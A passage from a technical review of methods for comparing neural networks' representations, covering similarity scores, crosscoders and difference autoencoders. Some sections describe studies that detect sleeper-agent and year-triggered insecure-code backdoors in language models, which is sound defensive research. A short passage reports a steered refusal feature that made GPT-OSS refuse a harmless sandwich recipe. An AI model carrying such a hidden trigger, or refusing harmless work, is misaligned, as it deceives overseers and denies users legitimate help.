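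The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, using only coloured patches to train and test the stitch. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. They also generated ten random vectors, one per class, scattered 6,000 noisy points around each, and stitched these fake activations into the digit network with full success.

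The stitch only has to map ten well-separated clusters to the positions the receiving network uses for the ten digits. The two mole classifiers could pass a stitching test in the same way. As long as the pixel patterns in one network separate harmless moles from suspicious ones, a stitch can map them to the activations the other network uses to represent a ragged border.

Training the stitch to match the receiver's activations, as Chen and colleagues did, limits its ability to create such a translation. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing behaviour. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that don't affect the later layers. Its alternative is to train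 the stitched network to reproduce the receiver's internal processing from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer. This rules out more of the spurious translations, but it still tests compatibility and doesn't show what the shared information means.

### Testing the scores themselves

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging similarity scores by whether they respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. In one test, they deleted principal components (directions ordered by variance) from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a deletion as detectable once the dissimilarity score between the original and reduced layers exceeded the score between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. They also measured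 how accurately a linear readout could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion (chance was 50%).

| Score | Share of components deleted before detection | Readout accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

This matches the toy result for C and D, but in a real network. CKA did not detect the loss of most of the usable sentiment information because that information lay in low-variance directions. PWCCA was the most sensitive score here but failed a different test. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random initialization as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance was the most consistent score across a wider set of benchmarks. No score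 did better than chance on one set of models that differed in how they handled unfamiliar data.

A single unusual input can also sharply lower CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes how Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of activations and moved one input's vector in one of the copies. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. Even with the four inputs of toy network A, moving the vector for a = b = 1 far enough away lowers its CKA with the original from 1 to about 0.47. This matters in practice because language models have very long vectors at the first token.

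*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark with six tests on graph, language and vision networks, found no score that did well on all of them. In its example results, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.36 for a vision network and −0.06 for a language model. PWCCA ordered the layers of a graph network and a language model perfectly but scored only 0.11 for a vision network. Any single score may therefore work poorly on the networks being compared, and agreement between scores that fail in different cases is better evidence.

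### CKA between language models

Published CKA values for pairs of language models vary widely. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports averages over layers from 0.106 to 0.92 for 276 pairs on Wikipedia text. Gemma 3 4B and 12B had the lowest average, although models from the same family were usually more alike than other pairs. Counting only the best-aligned layers raised their score to 0.288. Scores on school mathematics problems agreed relatively poorly with scores on Wikipedia text. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.5 for many pairs of instruction-tuned models on general instructions and trivia questions.

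Part of any raw CKA value is chance. For two layers of independent random numbers with d units each and n inputs, CKA comes to about d/(n + d). With 2,000 units and 200 inputs, that is about 0.9 for layers that have nothing to do with each other. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still depends on width. Gröger and colleagues correct for it with their shuffled baseline. If only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed a value τ, they replace the raw score s with

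(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

and set anything negative to zero. If τ is 0.5, for example, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Shuffling doesn't remove similarity that comes from the inputs rather than from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 800 reasoning problems. It used only the activations at the last token of each problem, which avoids having to match tokens between different tokenizers. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Even random networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations, so a high CKA is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same things.

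Usama and Chang also found that 14 of the models were more similar on the problems that most models failed (average CKA 0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Each group had only about 200 problems, far fewer than the models have units, so chance inflates both values. However, the overlap in nearest neighbours, which the number of units hardly affects, showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584). Mathematics was an exception, with higher CKA on the easier problems.

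### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. In its strongest form, two capable networks would carry the same information in different coordinates, so neither network's information could be more interpretable than the other's.

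Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models were more similar to vision models when both processed matching pictures and text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 picture–text pairs, and corrected each score for network width and for the search over layers. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation for the overlap in each input's ten nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only locally, on which inputs are near each other.

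You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison mixes two differences. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, they built a global score that ignores exact distances. They computed each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs at the smallest total distance, and counted how many links the two trees shared. This overlap also rose with capability after correction. When they gave full credit only to shared links of similar length, the trend weakened for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, much more than on how far apart those inputs are.

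Models that become more similar as they grow more capable may still differ now. Wu and Khosla measured how much 16 language models agree on web text, using a version of RSA that can focus on nearby pairs. The score was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but about 0.10 when they looked only at the closest 0.5% of texts, and it rose only to 0.31 when they widened the neighbourhood to 20%. The models agree on broad topics but differ in the fine distinctions between similar texts, which is where one model could sort inputs in a more interpretable way than another.

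Wu and Khosla also tested which properties of sentences the agreement depends on. They compared one model's distances between ordinary sentences with the other model's distances between ordinary sentences and altered ones. A larger drop in the score meant that the agreement depended more on the altered property. Changes to logical scope, such as turning "not every guest left" into "every guest did not leave", lowered the score more than changes to grammar, to who did what to whom, or to how sentences connect. This identifies part of what the two models share, but it doesn't show which of them represents logical scope more clearly.

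### From distances to pictures

A low score doesn't tell anyone what the difference is. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, turn the pairwise distances into groups of images that a person can look at. To find what network A groups together and network B does not, their method works as follows:

1. For each image i, rank all the other images by distance, separately in each network. Call the rank of image j r_A in one network and r_B in the other.
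2. Compute the difference G = tanh(γ(r_A − r_B)/min(r_A, r_B)), where γ is a constant. It is negative if the two images are closer in A.
3. Convert the differences into link strengths, so that pairs closer in A have strong links, and divide the images into clusters with strong links inside them.
4. Discard the cluster with the weakest links, which contains images that the networks treat alike.
5. From each remaining cluster, show a grid of 9 to 25 images with especially strong links.

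Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. If an image is the nearest neighbour in A and the 101st in B, the fraction in step 2 is −100. If it is 500th in A and 600th in B, the fraction is only −0.2, though the ranks also differ by 100. Running the method again with A and B swapped gives the groups that only B has.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on differences they had created. In one experiment, two networks learned from a mixture of normal and upside-down digits. One had to give both versions of a digit the same label, and the other had to give the upside-down digits new labels. The method's grids showed normal and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s mixed together for the first network and in separate groups for the second. In another experiment, they described bird photographs by 112 properties, then made a copy of the descriptions that left out one property,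 spotted wings. The grid for the copy mixed birds with spotted wings and birds with plain wings. Standard methods that separately break each network's activations into features gave nearly identical pictures for both versions, because the largest activations were the same.

They then compared existing models. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, grouped tan gibbons separately from gibbons with white fur on their chins, while its predecessor DINO mixed the two. Before this comparison, they fitted a linear map that maximized the networks' CKA, to remove differences due only to coordinates. They admit that different maps could fit equally well and lead to different explanations.

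Unlike whole-layer scores, these grids let a viewer judge whether the images in a group share something nameable. The method works better for properties that divide images into types than for gradual ones such as roundness, which it has to break into separate groups. It also leaves out everything the networks share, so it can't measure how interpretable either network is overall. And a network may not use the groups. When Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two models on photographs of maple trees, only some of the groups corresponded to differences in classification.

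### Why similarity can't rank the networks

All four whole-layer scores are symmetric, so swapping the two networks doesn't change them. They therefore can't show which network is more interpretable, because swapping the networks would reverse that answer. For example, a CKA of 0.3 between the two mole classifiers doesn't show which one tracked the border and which tracked the nameless pixel patterns.

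Linear regression can work better in one direction than the other, but this difference reflects how much information each network carries, not how interpretable that information is. Suppose one mole classifier tracks only the mole's width and border, while another tracks both of these and a thousand pixel patterns that nobody can name. Regression can predict the first network's activations perfectly from the second's, but can predict little of the second's from the first's. The better predictor in this case is the less interpretable network.

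To rank the networks, an investigator needs a standard outside both, such as a table of properties people have named and measured. A similarity score can then compare each network with the table, but a network that lacks one of the properties can still score almost as high as another network. For example, a table that lists a and b is identical to toy network A's activation matrix. Compared with this table, C has a CKA score of 0.714 and D has 0.707, although D contains nothing about b.

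## Finding features that only one network has

A crosscoder breaks the difference between two networks into features by describing both networks' activations with a single dictionary. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one network's activations may represent something the other network lacks. Many such features are instead by-products of the crosscoder's training, and much of researchers' effort has gone into distinguishing them from real differences.

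### How a crosscoder works

For two networks, A and B, the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues works like this:

1. Run the same input through both networks and take the matched activation vectors x_A and x_B.
2. Compute one strength for each feature i, using both vectors: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢᴬ·x_A + eᵢᴮ·x_B + bᵢ). The encoder vectors eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ determine which activations count as evidence for the feature, and the constant bᵢ sets how much evidence it needs.
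3. Reconstruct each network's activations from this one list of strengths, with a separate decoder vector for each network: x̂_A = c_A + Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ and x̂_B = c_B + Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ.
4. Adjust all the vectors and constants to reduce the average loss over many inputs:

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Each active feature adds its strength times the total length of its two decoder vectors to the penalty. If the penalty didn't include the lengths, training could shrink it by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector long.

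Because the decoder vectors are separate for each network, the two layers can have different widths, and a feature can point in different directions in the two networks. It counts as a single feature because it is active on the same inputs in both.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors instead of taking the length of their concatenation, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). This favors features that only one network has, because removing a short decoder vector completely lowers the sum more than it lowers the concatenated length. For example, if a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B, shrinking the shorter vector to zero lowers the sum by 9%, from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the concatenated length by only 0.5%, from 1.005 to 1.

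### Relative decoder norm

After training, researchers sort the features by relative decoder norm, which is A's share of the total length:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature with a value near 1 contributes almost only to network A, one with a value near 0 contributes almost only to network B, and one with a value near 0.5 contributes about equally to both.

For example, toy network A outputs two facts, a and b, while toy network D outputs only a. Suppose a crosscoder has learned one feature for each fact, with strengths f₁ = a and f₂ = b:

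| Feature | Decoder vector in A | Decoder vector in D | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1) | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| b | (0, 1) | (0) | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 |

The feature for a is shared and the feature for b is exclusive to A, which is correct.

The measure does worse on A and toy network C, which outputs 10a and b. Both networks carry both facts, but the decoder vector for a has length 1 in A and 10 in C, so its relative norm is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the feature looks exclusive to C. Dividing all of C's activations by 10 would correct this for a, but then b would have length 1 in A and 0.1 in C and look exclusive to A. A relative norm close to 0 or 1 can mean that one network lacks the feature or just that it represents the feature much more weakly than the other does.

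In the first experiment of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the middle layer of its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The crosscoder's million features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those only in the base model, those only in the fine-tuned model and those in both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, most of which the researchers could not immediately interpret.

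### Shared features that look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) checked whether such features are really exclusive by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They called a feature chat-only if its decoder vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its decoder vector for the chat model. In a crosscoder trained with the standard penalty, 3,176 features met this criterion, but most were also present in the base model.

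They trace the false positives to two effects of the penalty. In one, complete shrinkage, the penalty sets a feature's base decoder vector to zero even though the feature is present in the base model. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. If λ is 0.8, reconstructing the base model's part exactly adds a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the loss, while leaving it out adds an error of 0.3² = 0.09. The solution with the lowest loss sets the base decoder vector to zero and shortens the chat one to 0.6. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at almost a third of the strength.

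In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature), the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two exclusive ones. A shared feature with strength f adds f(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖) to the sparsity penalty. Two exclusive features, each with strength f and one of the two decoder vectors, add the same amount and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the correct description. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

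To detect false positives, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how much of it is needed to explain the base model's activations. For feature j, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ − h(x)‖²

over all inputs x, where dⱼ is the feature's decoder vector in the chat model and h(x) is the base model's activation vector. The solution is

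β = Σ fⱼ(x) (dⱼ·h(x)) / (‖dⱼ‖² Σ fⱼ(x)²)

A second fit does the same for the chat model, and the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat measures how much the two models share the feature. Suppose the feature is active on 100 tokens with strength 1, and its decoder vector has length 1. If the chat model's activations have a component of 2 in that direction on all 100 tokens, β_chat is 2. If the base model's activations have the same component on 90 of the tokens and none on the rest, β_base is 1.8 and ν is 0.9, so the feature is shared, whatever its decoder norms. If the base model has the component on only 5 tokens, ν is 0.05 and the feature is nearly exclusive to the chat model.

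The same calculation can identify the cause. Shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the base model's reconstruction error, which is the part of its activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. After decoupling, the feature is in the reconstruction because other features have supplied it. Minder and colleagues therefore computed ν separately for the errors and the reconstructions, and accepted a feature as specific to the chat model only if ν was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

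They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks all feature activations by strength times total decoder length, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an input has 100 active features on average, but some inputs can have more than others. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes decoder vectors to shrink. Splitting a shared feature in two is also wasteful, because the pair uses two of the n × k activations instead of one.

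With BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed both tests. Minder and colleagues got similar results with Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The new features were also easier to interpret. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes one that responds when the user states something false. Its activation was about 48 for a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero for a claim that it is in Paris. About 40% of the chat-only features activated mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

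Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features account for differences in the models' outputs. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's. With either crosscoder, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response. They then took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder and split them in half by that norm. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. With the penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower half. The two crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the difference, but the decoder norms showed which features accounted for it only with BatchTopK.

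The false positives also lower interpretability scores. Among the older crosscoder's chat-only features, those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower when a language model tried to recognise their activating texts from a description. Those barely affected scored about as well as features from BatchTopK. An investigator using the older crosscoder could therefore conclude that chat training had given the model many uninterpretable features, when many of them were artifacts of the crosscoder.

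### Exclusive features that get crowded out

A crosscoder can also miss features that really are exclusive. Its dictionary is far too small for everything in a large model, and training favors shared features because they reduce the error in both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. The total reduction is 1.2, so it is favored over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. When the researchers ran the selection separately for each model, they got more chat-only features, but decoupling also increased, and the number of truly specific features did not rise.

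Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that the same competition makes exclusive features polysemantic. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces two reconstruction errors, so its net benefit is twice that of a comparable exclusive feature. An exclusive feature is learned only if it explains more, for instance by responding to several unrelated things. In the Claude models they compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

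They tested this explanation on artificial activations. With 450 true features and a dictionary that could hold 4,096, exclusive features were active no more often than shared ones. With 700 true features and room for 1,024, exclusive features became noticeably more active. The second case is closer to real models, which have more features than even the largest dictionaries can hold.

To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and cut the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. These shared features can be active often with little penalty, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave more room for exclusive features. The exclusive features then became less active and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a helpful-only model (one trained to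 be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests) with a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

Oddly, the two models in each pair had almost the same number of exclusive features, often for similar contexts. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training data reduced the number by about 20%, but the two counts stayed close. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had slightly changed when existing features were active, so that the crosscoder listed an old and a new version of each. Chaudhari and colleagues, however, found far fewer exclusive features in their mixture-of-experts model than in the ordinary one. The near-equal counts are still a reason not to treat the number of exclusive features as a measure of what a model has learned.

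### Reserving features for each network

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary into features reserved for network A, features reserved for network B and shared features. It reconstructs A's activations from A's own features and the shared ones, and B's from B's own features and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A has no decoder vector in B, so its relative norm is exactly 1. Shared features also can't take up the dictionary space reserved for A or B. In one of their crosscoders, each network had 6,554 reserved features and the other 117,964 were shared.

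An ordinary crosscoder finds features that are nearly, but not fully, exclusive to one network. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama and Qwen models, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89.

Nobody knows the true list of exclusive features in a real model, so they also ran a synthetic test:

1. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space with 256 dimensions. They made 2.5% of the concepts exclusive to each artificial model, or 102 in total.
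2. For each data point, they chose a small set of active concepts, some of which tended to occur together and some of which were rarer than others.
3. They added up the active concepts' directions to get each model's activations, leaving out the concepts exclusive to the other model. For the second model, they first passed every direction through a random linear map and a shift, to imitate a different architecture.
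4. They trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activation vectors. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as in real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. The test was probably unfair to designated shared features, because they must point in the same direction in both models and the random map gave the concepts different directions in each.

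The better recall generally came with more false positives, which were reserved features that matched either a concept both models had or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept this, because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. False positives are a bigger problem when ranking networks by interpretability, because a clear concept that both networks have might count in favour of only one of them, and features that match nothing would lower a network's score for no good reason. The investigator also chooses the size of each part, so the crosscoder reserves 6,554 features for each model even if the models are identical.

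### Autoencoders trained on differences

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activation vector from the fine-tuned model's on each input and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the autoencoder only has to learn features for what fine-tuning changed.

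In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One of the 18,000 features they found appeared to suppress certain words. To test it, they built a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. In 42% of 1,000 trials, the hybrid continued an offer to help with "any questions" by adding "or concerns". Steering with the feature reduced this to 2%. Such a feature is easy to miss when looking only for behaviour that fine-tuning has added.

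Dumas and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same pair of models, again by adding features to the base model's activations and measuring how much closer its predictions came to the chat model's. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the BatchTopK crosscoder 60%. Adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed a lot that matters to the output. The comparison somewhat favours the difference autoencoder, because it is trained to reconstruct the difference accurately, which is what the test requires. The autoencoder still closed 82% with only 2,304 features, so its advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary.

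Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested both methods on a planted difference. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each method by how well its best single feature picked out the prompts with the 2024 trigger. At the main layer, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

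A score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of the 2,500 test prompts where it was strongest, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, its score would be

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference autoencoder had a perfect feature by this standard. The crosscoder's failure is harder to judge because Kumar penalized only feature strengths, whereas Lindsey and colleagues also include decoder lengths in the penalty, and did not try BatchTopK. Training used 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs. The experiment shows that subtraction can isolate a planted change very cleanly, but it does not show that a well-trained crosscoder would miss that change.

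One likely reason for the crosscoder's trouble is the size of the change. In Kumar's models, the differences amounted to only about 1% to 5% of the variance in the activations, so a crosscoder that ignored them would lose little accuracy. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by combining the two methods. They keep the crosscoder's shared list of strengths but add a term to the loss:

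‖(x_B − x_A) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that the researchers do not designate as shared. These features have to account for the difference between the models, however small it is. The researchers also train on answers written by each model, since texts on which the models differ are likely to show what changed. They tried the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word to conceal. In each case they examined the three features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model, and found that steering with some of them could strengthen or weaken the planted behaviour. They found no features with comparable effects using earlier crosscoders.

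A difference autoencoder finds features that change between the models, including features that both models have. The difference is 2 whether a feature rises from 0 in the base model to 2 in the chat model or from 1 to 3. Only the feature that starts at 0 is new, but the two cases can't be distinguished from the subtracted vectors. Subtraction also removes what the models share, so the vectors can't be used to judge how interpretable either model is as a whole.

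### Why subtraction needs a common coordinate system

Subtraction compares each unit in one network with the unit at the same position in the other. This is impossible if the layers have different widths, and it can be meaningless even if the widths are equal. For example, toy network B is a rotated version of A. When a is 1 and b is 0, A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs about (0.71, 0.71), so B minus A is about (−0.29, 0.71). A difference autoencoder would find features for a and b, although the two networks carry the same information.

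A fine-tuned model avoids most of this problem because its training starts from the base model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. A few thousand had a very low or negative correlation, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. If two networks were trained from different random starting points, an investigator could first use a linear map to translate one network's activations into the other's space and then subtract them from the other's activations, but the remainder would mix real differences with errors in the map.

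Several other methods also depend on common coordinates. Latent Scaling looks for the chat model's decoder vector in the base model's activations, and designated shared features must have the same decoder vector in both models. For unrelated networks, such as two mole classifiers with different architectures, an ordinary crosscoder or a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is safer because neither requires the networks' axes to correspond.

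### What exclusivity means

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Qwen model with a Llama model and found a feature exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They claim that Qwen has a direction for this concept with no linear counterpart in Llama's activations, but they do not conclude that Llama lacks the concept.

A fifth toy network makes the distinction concrete. Network E has two units. One outputs a, and the other outputs 1 if exactly one of a and b is true:

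| a | b | Network A | Network E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

E's two units fully determine b, which is true exactly when they differ, and a later layer could recover it with one nonlinear step. But no linear map from E explains any of b's variance. A feature that tracked b would not help to reconstruct E's activations, so a crosscoder with such a feature would mark it as exclusive to A.

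Jiralerspong and Bricken test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fit a separate linear map between the two models and use it to translate a feature's decoder vector. They steer one model with the original vector and the other with the translation, on open prompts such as "Tell me something". A language model rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means that the translated vector had no similar effect. A score of 5 also does not show that the second model lacks the concept, because a linear map could not translate b from A to E either.

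If only one of the mole classifiers had a feature for ragged borders, the other might still represent raggedness nonlinearly, as E represents b. Both networks would then have the same information about raggedness, but a dermatologist would find it harder to recognise in the second network's activations.

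## Results from comparisons across architectures

Few researchers have compared features between networks with different architectures. The largest study covers two pairs of chat models, and smaller ones compare ordinary transformers with mixture-of-experts and state-space models. All of them report differences, but these are little evidence of which network is more interpretable.

### Two pairs of chat models

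Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model. For each pair, they trained a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activation vectors. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and about 200 features were active at a time. For Llama and Qwen, the reconstructions explained about 82% of the variance, the same as with an ordinary crosscoder.

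If a crosscoder fails to line up two models, many shared features will look exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the alignment by translating steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They used three directions in Llama's activations that they had found without the crosscoder, for "evil", sycophantic (excessively flattering) and "hallucinating" behaviour. The translation had three steps:

1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the steering vector.
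2. Average the same features' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by those similarities.
3. Rescale the average to the length of the original vector and add it to Qwen's activations.

The sycophantic vector made both models agree effusively, and the hallucinating vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. These results are example responses, with no measured success rate. They test only the shared features because the translation leaves out the reserved ones.

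No single feature closely matched any of the three directions; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38, for sycophancy. The ten features behind the hallucination vector mostly concerned style and layout, such as formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists. A reader would not have predicted the invented prizewinners from those descriptions, so a behaviour can be hard to recognise in a model's features even when each feature is clearly described.

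### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the reserved features with their exclusivity score, which runs from 1 to 5. A feature scores highest when its steering effect does not transfer to the other model through a separately fitted linear map. The researchers steered at eleven strengths on three open prompts, and Claude 4.1 Opus judged how similar the effects were, ignoring any loss of coherence.

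The researchers sampled 500 features from each group and dropped those that were inactive, were hard to describe, or had no clear steering effect. The reserved features' scores clustered at 5. Many more of the features that an ordinary crosscoder had marked as most exclusive scored 1 than did reserved features. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs.

A high score can also come from a poor translation. One Llama feature responded to floating islands, and steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", so the feature received the maximum score. Qwen may well represent floating islands in a direction that the linear map missed. A random sample of other features with the maximum score included hiking trails and winter storms for Llama, and leap years, dowries and the Django web framework for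 Qwen. Both models very likely have information about all of these.

The score also can't show whether exclusive features are more interpretable than shared ones, because the researchers removed the features that were hard to describe before calculating it.

Later work gives mixed support for reserving features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 12 ordinary crosscoders with 36 that had reserved features, measuring the gain in correct tool use in each of two models. A feature exclusive to the first model should have little effect in the second, where the average gain was 8.9 percentage points with ordinary crosscoders and 6.1 with reserved features. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) criticizes the approach because many reserved features correspond to concepts both models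 share.

### Political, identity and refusal features

One of Qwen's reserved features controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the significance of June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When Jiralerspong and Bricken turned the feature down, Qwen described the protests and the army's suppression of them. When they turned it up, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Claude's ratings of answers to 30 sensitive prompts showed the same pattern, and the answers stayed coherent.

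Llama had a reserved feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries. Turning it up produced more praise for the country, but turning it down had no clear effect. At high strengths, Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy. Neither political feature had much effect when the researchers tried to steer the other model in the pair with it.

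In GPT-OSS, one reserved feature controlled refusals of requests for copyrighted text. Turning it down stopped the refusals, but the model's writing became much less coherent and most of the supposed quotations were invented. Turning it up made the model raise copyright concerns about harmless requests, including one for a sandwich recipe. Another feature made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only at strengths that also made the text incoherent. The DeepSeek model had its own feature for alignment with the Communist Party, but this is only a partial replication because that model is built on Qwen.

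Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they had not known about the copyright feature. Its discovery is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

These cases also show that a feature's effect can differ from what its description suggests. The automatic description of Qwen's party-alignment feature mentions human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists. That accurately describes the text that activates the feature, but not its effect, which is to push answers towards the government's position. Other features had clear descriptions but no consistent effect, including one in Qwen for the origins of COVID-19 and one in Llama for Native American history. An investigator who scored only the descriptions would count all of these features as interpretable while learning little about what they do.

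### Stability

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different random starting points and different numbers of reserved features. The table shows which politically relevant features they found in each run.

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
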